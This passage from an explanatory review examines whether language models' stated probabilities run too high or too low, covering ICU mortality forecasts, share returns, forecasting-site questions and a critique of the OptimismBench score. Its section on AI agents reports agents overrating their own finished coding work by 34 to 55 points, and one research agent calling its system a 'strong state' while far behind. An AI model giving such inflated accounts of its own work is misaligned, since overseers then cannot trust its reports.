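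Forecasts of death after bleeding inside the brain appear to have been much further off. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients in Taiwan, 86 of whom (20%) died in hospital. They tried a plain prompt, one with example patients, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with both additions.

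The study includes no formal calibration analysis, and Kuo and colleagues warn against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration. But their published error rates allow a partial check. With the plain prompt, 237 patients received a risk of at least 50%, and 149 of these received about 86% or more. Even if every patient received the lowest risk consistent with those counts, the forecasts would add up to about 172 deaths, twice the actual number. The forecasts were therefore too high by at least about 20 percentage points on average. Of the 149 patients given a risk of about 86% or more, 65 (44%) died.

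The same calculation for all four prompts gives minimum average forecasts between 30% and 47%. The 47% comes from the prompt with example patients but no step-by-step reasoning. All the examples were patients who had died, which Kuo and colleagues think may have contributed. Adding these examples to the plain prompt raised the share of survivors with a stated risk of at least 50% from 44% to 62%, while the AUC changed little, from 0.874 to 0.861.

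The thresholds that best separated patients who died from those who survived also indicate that ChatGPT overstated risk. Kuo and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity (the share of survivors correctly left unflagged). For a calibrated forecaster, that threshold would equal the death rate, about 20% here, because flagging a patient raises expected sensitivity more than it lowers expected specificity only if the patient's risk is above the death rate. A conventional machine-learning model trained on patients from the same hospitals had a best threshold of 16%, while ChatGPT's was between 74% and 88%, depending on the prompt.

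One objection is that ChatGPT's numbers may have been closer to severity scores than probabilities. It was instructed to give each patient a number between 0 and 1 representing the "relative" likelihood of death, and it scored all 435 patients in a single batch. Doctors or relatives who read 0.86 as an 86% chance of death would still be badly misled.

The largest overstatement comes from *MedJev* (2026), a study of a language model for quick medical decisions. Without any adjustment to local data, the model's average forecast of death in hospital was 31.2%, 12 times the actual rate of 2.6%. The unsigned calibration error was 0.286, the same size as the mean signed error. The two match only when the forecasts err in the same direction in every group, so the model was too pessimistic about both low-risk and high-risk patients.

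When an event is rare, an unsigned error can show whether forecasts were too high or too low on average, even if the average forecast wasn't published. On the same task, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B had an unsigned error of 0.426, or 42.6 percentage points. Underestimates can account for at most 2.6 of those points, because only 2.6% of patients died and a forecast can't go below zero. The average forecast must therefore have been at least 40%.

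GPT-4o also leaned heavily towards warning of death when researchers allowed it to answer only yes or no. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave the model notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for emergency patients with acute kidney failure at a Boston hospital. They told it to answer "Yes" if the notes suggested a risk of death in hospital. It answered "Yes" for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived.

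In the original data, 19% of patients died, but the researchers removed most survivors so that deaths made up half the sample. At the original death rate, a "yes" would mean about a 20% chance of death and a "no" about 11%, so the answer would tell a doctor little. A "yes" can still be correct for a patient who survived, since a patient with a 20% chance of dying is at risk. The result shows that the model had a low threshold for answering "yes", which is different from overstating a probability.

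### Survival with cancer, and studies of ranking alone

Much of the research on doctors' optimism concerns cancer survival, but there is less evidence about how language models forecast it. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) tested leading models that had not been trained on the two patient groups it used. The models ranked patients less well than random survival forests, a conventional machine-learning method, for every cancer type in both groups.

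That study also measured D-calibration, which applies to forecasts that give each patient a full distribution of survival times. If the distributions are right, about a tenth of patients should die within the shortest tenth of their own distribution, another tenth within the next, and so on. Too many early deaths would mean the forecasts were too optimistic. The models' D-calibration differed between the groups, so a model that is well calibrated for one group of cancer patients may not be for another.

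Saluja, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs*, used 593 pathology reports to test whether GPT-4o and other models could predict which patients would outlive the average for their type of cancer. The task proved difficult, and the published scores measure only how often the models were right. The researchers also remarked that models without a reference survival time tended towards extremes, either too optimistic or too pessimistic. They gave no figures for this, but such errors would lower the slope without necessarily shifting the average forecast.

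In a small pilot published as a conference abstract in 2026, ChatGPT and an oncologist read one clinical note for each of 22 patients with gastrointestinal cancer. They rated survival at four dates as likely (over 75%), possible or unlikely (under 25%). When ChatGPT rated survival "likely", 87% to 100% of the patients survived. The oncologist rarely chose "likely" and often underestimated survival. ChatGPT was more optimistic than the oncologist but apparently no more than the outcomes justified, although 22 patients are too few to establish either point.

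Other studies show how well models rank patients by risk but not whether their probabilities are too high or too low. *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models for the risk of death within 28 days in severe pneumonia, using data from 599 patients, about 30% of whom died. ChatGPT's AUC was 0.78. The prompt warned the models that errors could cause serious harm or death, which could have shifted their probabilities.

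Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on predicting deaths from sepsis and on two diagnostic tasks. They note that AUC measures ranking regardless of calibration, but all four of their measures assess ranking or classification, not calibration.

The table shows the direction of error by task. The minimum averages are calculations from the published figures.

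| Task | Source and model | Forecasts and outcomes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed cerebral ischaemia, day 1 data | Ay and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Thinking | Intercept −0.04 | None detected |
| Delayed cerebral ischaemia, data to day 5 | Ay and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Thinking | Intercept −0.35 | Pessimistic |
| Death in hospital after brain haemorrhage | Kuo and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Instant | Average at least 30% to 47%, by prompt; 20% died | Pessimistic |
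| Death in hospital | *MedJev*, its own model | Average 31.2%; 2.6% died | Pessimistic |
| Death in hospital | *MedJev*, Qwen3.5-9B | Average at least 40%; 2.6% died | Pessimistic |
| Death in hospital with acute kidney failure | Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues, GPT-4o | "Yes" for 87% of survivors | Towards alarm, but no stated probability |
| Outliving the average for a cancer | Saluja and colleagues, several models | Extremes both ways, no figures | Unclear |
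| Death within 28 days from pneumonia | Lin and colleagues, five models | Ranking and classification | Unknown |
| Death within 30 days from sepsis | Bigan and Dufour, two models | Ranking and classification | Unknown |

Ten of the studies in this section test language models on real patients. Four of them, by Kuo, Saluja, Lin, Bigan and their colleagues, list only measures of ranking or classification for those models. No forecast in the table is about whether a treatment will work, one of the questions patients are most likely to ask.

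### Why the stated risks run high

Every clear skew in the table is pessimistic, but this doesn't show that language models are pessimistic about patients in general. They may instead lack information about how common the outcome is in a particular hospital. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that, across a wide range of prediction tasks, models often misjudged the absolute scale of risk even when they ranked cases well. Without the death rate, a model may keep its forecasts near the middle of the scale, which overstates rare events and understates common ones. This could explain much of the error in *MedJev*, where only 2.6% of patients died, but not the Taiwanese results, where ChatGPT gave about a third of the patients a risk of around 86% or more.

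The records may also mislead a model. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues found that the notes of survivors whom GPT-4o had wrongly flagged were about twice as long as those of survivors it had correctly cleared. They read some of the long notes, which were full of terms for severe illness and intensive treatment, while signs of improvement were sparse or qualified. That suggests the model overestimated the risk rather than being deliberately cautious. Treatment could also explain some of the false alarms, if it saved patients who really were in danger when the model made its forecast.

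The wording of the question may also matter. All the pessimistic results come from questions about a bad event. A model that overstates the chance of whatever event it is asked about would look pessimistic when asked about death and optimistic when asked about survival. The cancer pilot asked about survival, and ChatGPT's forecasts were more optimistic than the oncologist's, but the sample is far too small to test this idea. A better test would ask the same model for the chance of death and the chance of survival for the same patients.

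### Correcting forecasts with local data

A hospital that knows what happened to its patients can recalibrate a model's forecasts without changing the model. The hospital fits the regression described above to past forecasts and outcomes, then uses a and b to convert new forecasts. In the 200-patient example, adding 0.29 to the log-odds turns a stated 20% into 25%. As long as the slope is positive, the ranking of patients by risk stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

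In *MedJev*, recalibration on labelled patients cut the unsigned error for forecasts of death in hospital from 0.286 to 0.007. The average skew can't be larger than the unsigned error, so at most 0.7 percentage points of skew remained. For long hospital stays, readmissions and admissions from the emergency department, the unsigned error after recalibration was between 0.024 and 0.041.

Further training can have a similar effect. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a language model learned to predict risk from patients' measurements over time. After it had learned from worked examples, its average unsigned error across the study's datasets was 0.180. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, then reduced this to 0.038.

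Recalibration works whether the skew comes from a wrong estimate or from deliberate shading, so its success doesn't reveal the cause. It requires new patients and questions to resemble those used to fit the correction. *MedJev* found that corrections fitted to one task did not reliably carry over to another. A new prompt can also make a correction obsolete, as the range of ChatGPT's forecasts in Taiwan suggests. So can a new version of the model, and both Ay's and Kuo's teams used ChatGPT through its website, which didn't show them exactly which version they were using. People at home who ask a chatbot about a sick relative normally get uncorrected forecasts, because nobody has compared the forecasts given to people like them with what happened to the patients.

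A correction that is right on average can still leave individual groups with skewed forecasts. Taking 7.2 points off every PREDICT forecast of five-year survival would remove the average overestimate. But forecasts for women with no other illnesses would then be about 6 points too low, and forecasts for those with five or more would still be 27 points too high. Conformal prediction, another way of adjusting forecasts with past cases, can have the same problem. It gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, chosen so that, for example, 90% of the sets contain the true outcome. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues reached that target overall, but the sets contained the true outcome for 99.7% of the patients who died and only 81.1% of those who survived.

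The amount of local data limits recalibration too. With 200 patients and a 25% death rate, chance alone leaves an error of about 3 percentage points in the corrected average. A hospital with thousands of past cases can correct the forecasts more precisely, but training a conventional model may work better. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, locally trained models ranked patients better than GPT models in two hospital datasets, even when prompts included example patients.

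Bigan and Dufour found that language models did better, on average, when fewer than 50 patients were available for training. In their sepsis data, where 16% of patients died, a group of 50 would include about eight deaths, and the standard error of the death rate would be about 5 percentage points. The hospitals that would benefit most from a language model's ranking may therefore have too few cases to correct the skew in its forecasts.

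## Forecasts checked against outcomes in finance, law and planning

The clearest medical results came from questions about death, where language models tended to overstate the risk. Outside medicine, people more often ask about something they hope for, such as a profit, a win in court or a finished project. The few studies that have checked forecasts of these outcomes mostly found them too high, which suggests that models' errors are not pessimistic everywhere.

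### Share prices and earnings

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on share prices. It tested GPT-4o on 100 random months between 1926 and 2023, with 100 stocks in each. The model received up to ten years of each stock's monthly returns, without the company's name so that it couldn't use memorized later returns. It then forecast the next month's return, along with a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

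Across 9,959 cases, the average forecast was a gain of 2.2% in a month, and the average actual gain was 1.1%. Compounded over a year, these are gains of 30% and 14%. The actual average is less certain than it would be with 9,959 independent cases, because stocks tend to rise and fall together and the sample covers only 100 months. But the average forecast was also higher than the past returns in the prompt, which averaged 1.4% a month.

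Fewer than 1 in 200 forecasts were negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's training text may contain the economic idea that expected returns shouldn't fall below zero. This idea can explain only part of the excess, because the upper half of the forecasts was also too high compared with historical averages.

The low and high figures were much better. The actual return fell between them 76.9% of the time, close to the intended 80%, and exceeded the high figure 12.7% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The same answer was therefore too optimistic about the average and slightly too pessimistic about the best case.

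The direction of the skew also depended on recent returns. When GPT-4o ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week, it gave last week's return more than ten times as much weight as the previous week's. Human contestants gave it about three times as much weight as the previous week's. Actual returns tended to reverse, so both GPT-4o and the contestants ranked recent winners too high and recent losers too low. These errors cancel out across a ranking, because one stock can move up only if another moves down.

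Human forecasters in finance are often optimistic too. *The Excess Returns of "Quality" Stocks* (2016) reported that analysts' one-year price targets from 2003 to 2012 were too high by 0.08 on average, with a median of 0.06. It suggested that one reason was a conflict of interest, since most analysts have an incentive to recommend buying. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) found persistent optimism in analysts' forecasts of earnings per share that shrank as the announcement approached. A brief search found no study that scored language models' earnings forecasts against actual earnings.

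Company executives' ranges were much less reliable than GPT-4o's. In a survey that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the ranges executives gave with 80% confidence contained the actual return only 36% of the time. However, the executives forecast the whole market, while GPT-4o forecast individual stocks.

### Court cases and claims

A brief search also found no study that scored language models' forecasts of court rulings or insurance claims against the outcomes. Such a study would be harder to design than a medical one because many disputes settle, so the cases that reach a ruling may differ from the ones users ask about.

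Researchers would also need to know which side the user is on. If a model overstates tenants' chances against their landlords by 10 points, the same estimate is too optimistic for a tenant who asks and too pessimistic for a landlord.

### AI agents' forecasts of their own success

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files and editing code. Users who give an agent a task need to know how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult coding tasks and asked other agents running on the same model to estimate the probability of success.

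| Model | Tasks that succeeded | Forecast three quarters of the way through | Error | Forecast after the work | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | +12 | 73% | +38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | +45 | 77% | +55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | −10 | 61% | +34 |

With 100 tasks, the success rates have standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so chance can't explain the errors in the last column. The evidence that Claude's forecasts were too low is weaker, at just over two standard errors. Its average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The forecasts fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline was of little use in telling them apart.

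Requiring the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving a probability lowered their forecasts by up to 15 points, but the forecasts remained too high. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about the same amount for good and bad work. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad work, although those differences could be due to chance. Recalibration of the kind hospitals can use did far better than having agents look for bugs first, with an unsigned error of 0.01 against 0.30.

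The gap may also narrow because models get better at coding. An agent that always forecasts a 75% chance of success becomes calibrated once it succeeds 75% of the time, even if it still can't predict which tasks it will fail.

Kaddour and colleagues had no human forecasters for comparison, and they asked whether a task would succeed, not how long it would take. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on AI research, describes similar optimism but doesn't measure how common it was. One agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the score to beat was 3,395.

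### Questions that usually resolve "no"

Forecasting sites have hundreds of questions with known answers, but most studies that use them report only how accurate the models were. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is an exception. It tested three older models on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. On average, all three gave "yes" too high a probability, with a mean signed error of +11.8 points for GPT-4o, +7.1 for Claude Sonnet and +14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The unsigned errors were almost the same size as the signed ones, so nearly all the error was toward "yes".

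Averaged over the three models, the lean towards "yes" was 24.9 points for technology, 12.1 for health and 7.9 for economics, though each of these topics had only 24 to 40 questions. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the human forecasters on the site leaned about as far in technology (25.0 points) but hardly at all in health (−1.6) or economics (+0.1).

Some answers may have leaked to the models, because they made their forecasts after the events. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were almost certain and right. Errors on those questions were close to zero, which lowered the average error. Without those questions, the three errors would be roughly 16, 10 and 19 points, but excluding them may also remove easy questions that the models answered without any leak.

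A lean towards "yes" isn't necessarily optimism. Most questions on these sites resolve "no". The share is about 70% on Metaculus's main feed and was 67% for the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. Metaculus put it at 80% in an earlier tournament. When "no" is this common, several kinds of forecaster will look alike, and the table shows the average forecasts of three.

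| Forecaster | Good events, 30% happen | Bad events, 30% happen | Good events, 70% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Hopeful | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Stays near 50% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

All three forecasters overestimate the probability of rare good events by 10 percentage points, so they would all look optimistic in a study limited to such events. Questions about bad events would identify the hopeful forecaster, who underestimates their probability. The forecaster who stays near 50% would stand out on common events, where that forecaster's estimates are too low instead of too high.

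Spiro didn't separate good events from bad ones, so the 12-point error in health could reflect forecasts that were too pessimistic about outbreaks, too optimistic about vaccines, or both. Researchers also can't correct for a general tendency to answer "yes", because *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found no systematic tendency to agree, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

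The newest tournament results show large gains in AI forecasters' accuracy, but not whether their remaining errors come from predicting "yes" too often or too seldom. Metaculus compared a team of its ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professional human forecasters. The score was 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the human team gave it. The average rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.3 in spring 2026, when the two teams' performance was no longer statistically distinguishable. This means the AI team went from giving the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the humans did to giving it about 1% less.

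Tournament forecasts may also be less skewed than ordinary chatbot answers. Metaculus told its own AI forecasters, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That advice pushes many forecasts towards "no", and a person asking about a job offer or a lawsuit is unlikely to include it.

Without such help or any news to read, models do little better than someone who knows only how often "yes" is the answer. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later questions, always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and always answering with the actual share of "yes" outcomes gave about 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, at most 0.033 better than that second constant forecast. This is slightly less than the 0.034 gained from knowing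 the base rate. Some of the models' improvement may come from memory, because these questions resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards and the training data of one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran to January 2026. Li and colleagues published no signed errors.

### Overconfidence is a different error

Many of these studies call models overconfident, meaning that their probabilities are too extreme, which can happen without any skew.

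In an influential early test, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Evaluating language models as risk scores*, 2024) gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in American census data and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Many of the models had both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

Cruz and colleagues measured confidence on questions with two lettered answers by the probability the model assigned to each letter. Base models assigned probabilities near 50%, while instruction-tuned models often assigned probabilities near 0% or 100%. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3 70B's average confidence in its preferred answer was 7 percentage points below its accuracy. After tuning, it was 22 points above.

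Most instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they wrote out a probability, as a chatbot would for a user, than in the lettered test. GPT-4o mini's unsigned error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its ability to rank people by income dropped only slightly. The effect of instruction tuning on calibration therefore depends on how researchers obtain the forecast.

These measures don't reveal skew, except in one extreme case. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2B always chose the higher income and was right for 37% of people. Its unsigned error of 0.63 is the gap between 37% and 100%, so it must have given nearly everyone close to a 100% chance of a high income. Skew also differed between groups. Instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores 17 and 13 points lower, on average, than they gave Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most other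 models showed no such striking gaps.

Later studies have produced conflicting results on how well calibrated models are. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found all of them overconfident, with unsigned errors from 0.12 to 0.40. Longer reasoning made calibration worse. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), every model selected was better calibrated than the market baseline. Longer reasoning improved scores in all eight pairs of AI forecasters that Metaculus compared in 2026, but those scores measure overall accuracy, not calibration alone.

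*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibration improved the Brier scores of tournament forecasters by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Their errors were therefore regular enough to correct, but the improvement could have come from removing overconfidence, a lean towards "yes", or both.

### One model, several directions

GPT-4o was too optimistic about share returns and gave "yes" too high a probability on Metaculus questions. In the intensive-care study by Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues, it flagged a risk of death for 87% of the patients who survived. That error was pessimistic, unlike the one on share returns, but the studies used different prompts and the intensive-care answers weren't probabilities.

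A tendency to overstate the probability of whatever event the question names would explain most of the yes-or-no results, including the false alarms about death and the coding agents' overestimates of their success. A tendency to stay near 50% would not, because the agents put their finished work's chance of success well above 50% when most of it failed. Neither tendency explains the forecasts of share returns, which involved no yes-or-no question.

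Claude models can also be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *OptimismBench* classed Anthropic's frontier models as mildly pessimistic, but Claude Opus 4.5 underrated its code while working on it and then overrated the finished code by 34 points.

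## Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

Checking forecasts against outcomes takes time, and for many everyday questions nobody records the outcome. *OptimismBench*, by Seonglae Cho and Adriano Koshiyama, tries to find the direction of a model's errors without knowing the outcomes. It asks a model for the chance that something succeeds and, separately, for the chance that it fails. The two answers should add up to 100%, and Cho and Koshiyama treat a higher total as optimism and a lower one as pessimism. Their method shows that the models' probabilities are inconsistent, which is a real fault but a different one from optimism.

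### Sixty scenarios, two questions each

The scenarios are short descriptions of ordinary situations, ten in each of six domains (academic, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects). In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material but finds some topics less familiar than others. Cho and Koshiyama ask the model for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate question, for the probability that the student doesn't. They wrote scenarios for which reasonable estimates range from 20% to 80%, without any statistics that would let a model calculate the answer. They instruct the model to estimate the probability regardless of whether the outcome is good or bad.

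Each question goes to the model on its own, five to ten times. The paired-sum score, which the paper calls Skew, is then

score = stated chance of success − (100 − stated chance of failure)

averaged over the 60 scenarios. In the paper's sample response, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, which scores 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, because some models gave them much more often than others, but including them changes no model's score by more than 1.3 points.

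Fourteen of the 16 models had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 to 3 points on either side of these averages, so chance doesn't explain them.

The scores are also fairly stable for each model. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

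Fifteen control questions gave the probability, for example by stating that an investor funds 10% of applicants. Every model scored zero on these, meaning no mismatch between its two answers. The models can therefore subtract a given probability from 100, and the mismatch appears when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

Scores differed most in the health domain, where six models ranged from −10.2 (Sonnet) to +19.9 (GPT-5.4-mini). These scenarios concern habits such as exercise and sleep, so they don't show how the models would answer questions about illness or treatment. The paper also overstates the 30-point gap by describing it as a 30-point difference in the models' answers about whether someone will keep exercising. The score adds two answers together, so a 15-point difference in each would produce the same gap.

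### Swapping success and failure

Without the brackets, the formula becomes

score = stated chance of success + stated chance of failure − 100

This formula treats the two answers identically, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change the score. If Cho and Koshiyama had called failing the exam the good outcome, every model would have received the same score and verdict. The score therefore can't distinguish a preference for good outcomes from a preference for bad ones.

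The table shows how far the verdict can be from the truth when the real chance of success is 60%.

| Stated success | Stated failure | Score | Verdict by the score | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | Unbiased | Too hopeful by 20 points in both answers |
| 50% | 70% | +20 | Optimistic | Too gloomy in both answers, by 10 and 30 points |
| 70% | 15% | −15 | Pessimistic | Too hopeful in both answers, by 10 and 25 points |
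| 70% | 50% | +20 | Optimistic | Overstates each event by 10 points |

The third row uses the example from the paper's abstract, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Those answers may not conflict, because a startup can survive for years without clearly succeeding or failing. The exam questions avoid this problem by using "passes" and "does not pass" as the two outcomes.

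A little algebra shows what the score does measure. Let p be the true chance of success in per cent. Let h be the number of points by which the forecaster favours success over failure, and let y be the number of points by which the forecaster overstates whichever event the question names. Then

stated success = p + y + h

stated failure = (100 − p) + y − h

Adding these and subtracting 100 leaves 2y, because the hope, h, cancels out. This requires no assumption about how the forecaster thinks, because any pair of answers can be written in this form. In the second row of the table, for instance, y is 10 and h is −20.

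Half the score is therefore the average amount by which a model overstates the chance of the event it is asked about. Researchers can calculate it without knowing any outcomes. For GPT-5.4 it is 5 points, and across the 16 models it runs from about −4 to +8. This overstatement is the lean towards "yes" that studies of forecasting sites couldn't separate from optimism. Of the three forecasters in the previous section, the one who leans towards "yes" by 10 points would score +20. The hopeful one and the one who stays near 50% would both score zero.

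Such a lean makes the answer users get depend on how they ask. If GPT-5.4 showed the same lean on medical questions, a patient who asked whether a treatment would work would get a forecast about 10 points better than if they had asked whether it would fail. Sonnet would give the better forecast when asked about failure.

The lean is too small to account for the worst hospital forecasts, which overstated the risk of death by more than 25 percentage points. But those forecasts came from other models and concerned rarer events, so the lean could have been larger there.

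### The paper's two components

Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise the problem. They split the score into the average stated chance of success minus 50 and the average stated chance of failure minus 50. When both are positive, they call the pattern "compound overclaim". They define classical optimism as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, and pessimism as the reverse. They write that GPT-5.4-mini's positive score comes from inflating both answers rather than from directional optimism, but they still count it among their fourteen optimistic models.

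The paper gives the two components for six models, based on a pilot with five runs per question. The midpoint in the last column is the average of the stated chance of success and 100 minus the stated chance of failure, which removes the lean towards the event named in the question.

| Model | Average stated success | Average stated failure | Pilot score | Midpoint for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
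| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

None of the six models fits the paper's definition of classical optimism. Haiku and Gemini Pro fit its definition of pessimism, although both are classed as optimistic in the headline result. Sonnet, supposedly pessimistic, understated the chances of both success and failure.

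The midpoints are much closer together than the scores. Overall, the models rated success about equally likely, and differed mainly in how much they overstated or understated the chance of whichever outcome they were asked about. Gemini Pro's midpoint is even slightly below Sonnet's.

The midpoint equals p + h, so it still can't be used to measure hope unless p is known. The paper's components have the same problem, because they are measured from 50% and nothing in the scenarios makes the true chance of success 50%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities while judging risks almost accurately, but "accurately" here means close to 50%. If the students and shopkeepers in the scenarios would succeed 43% of the time, Sonnet was right about success and put failure about 8 points too low.

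According to the limitations section, the score measures internal consistency, not deviation from human judgement, and a human comparison is still to come. Elsewhere the paper advises readers to interpret the size of a score relative to other models. Neither caution addresses the score's sign, on which the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" depend. A brief search found no published criticism or revision of the paper.

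An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), asked models how likely a situation was to happen to an abstract subject and to the model itself. A model counted as optimistic if it gave itself a higher chance of a good situation than the subject, or a lower chance of a bad one. This test can detect a preference for good outcomes, but it concerns the model's own prospects, while users ask about theirs. A test of optimism about users would have to change which outcome is good while keeping the evidence the same.

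### A warning, a friend and some good news

Several of the paper's robustness checks are convincing only if the score measures optimism. In one, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, a drop the paper gives as 3.6 points. They compare this drop with the score of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

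That comparison mixes two quantities. If the average covers both questions, a fall of 3.6 points in each answer lowers their sum by 7.2, which would remove most of the score. If the average covers only the success questions, a third is right as long as the answers about failure stayed the same. GPT-5.4's score under the warning would settle this, but the paper doesn't give it.

A model that followed the warning perfectly would give lower chances of success and higher chances of failure, but its score might not change. For example, moving from 55% for each to 50% for success and 60% for failure makes the forecasts less hopeful, but the two still add up to 110%, so the score stays at +10. If the score still shows a bias after the warning, it may only be one that the warning didn't mention.

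The same cancellation may affect a check for sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they would like. Cho and Koshiyama told the models that the person in the scenario was "you" or a close friend, and found changes of less than 2 points. If they measured the change in the score, or in the average of both answers, a model could have raised its estimate of the user's chance of success by 10 points and lowered its estimate of the chance of failure by 10, and the measured change would have been zero.

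They also added one sentence of good or bad news to each scenario, for example that the student had already solved several practice questions. Good news raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. GPT-5.4's score stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative, which the paper presents as evidence of a stable direction. But sensible updating would also leave the scores' signs unchanged, since good news should raise the chance of success and lower the chance of failure by the same amount. The check does show that a single sentence can move a forecast by more than most of the scores in the benchmark.

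### Base models and chat models

One experiment in the paper compares the base and chat versions of eleven models. The two versions in each pair share the same architecture and pre-training, so a difference in their scores probably comes from post-training, the further training that only the chat version has had.

| Model | Base score | Chat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
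| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

All five Qwen scores fell and all four Llama scores rose. Models in a family share much of their training recipe, so these are better read as one result for Qwen and one for Llama than as nine independent results. If the models were independent and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the probability would be 1 in 32 for five falls and 1 in 16 for four rises. The Mistral result is weak evidence because only 11% of the base model's answers were usable, compared with around 60% for the two larger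 Llama base models.

These changes may have nothing to do with hope. Across both kinds of question, Gemma-2-2b's answers averaged about 41% before post-training and 68% after it, whereas coherent answers would average 50%. A very small model might also overlook the word "not" and answer the same question twice, which would score +20 if it answered 60% both times and −20 if it answered 40%.

The experiment therefore half supports the abstract's conclusion that alignment "tilts" a model's probabilities. Post-training clearly changed how the answers added up, but it didn't consistently make the models more or less coherent, since five of the eleven moved closer to a score of zero and six moved further away. The experiment can't show whether post-training made any of them more hopeful.

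### Recommendations and salience

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to two other kinds of rating. For recommendations, each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action, and then the alternative. Six of the seven models scored between −13 and −70, and Mistral Large scored +5.5. For salience, each model rated the significance of the opportunities and of the risks, and all seven scored between +16 and +42. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when they make recommendations but favor opportunities when they judge importance.

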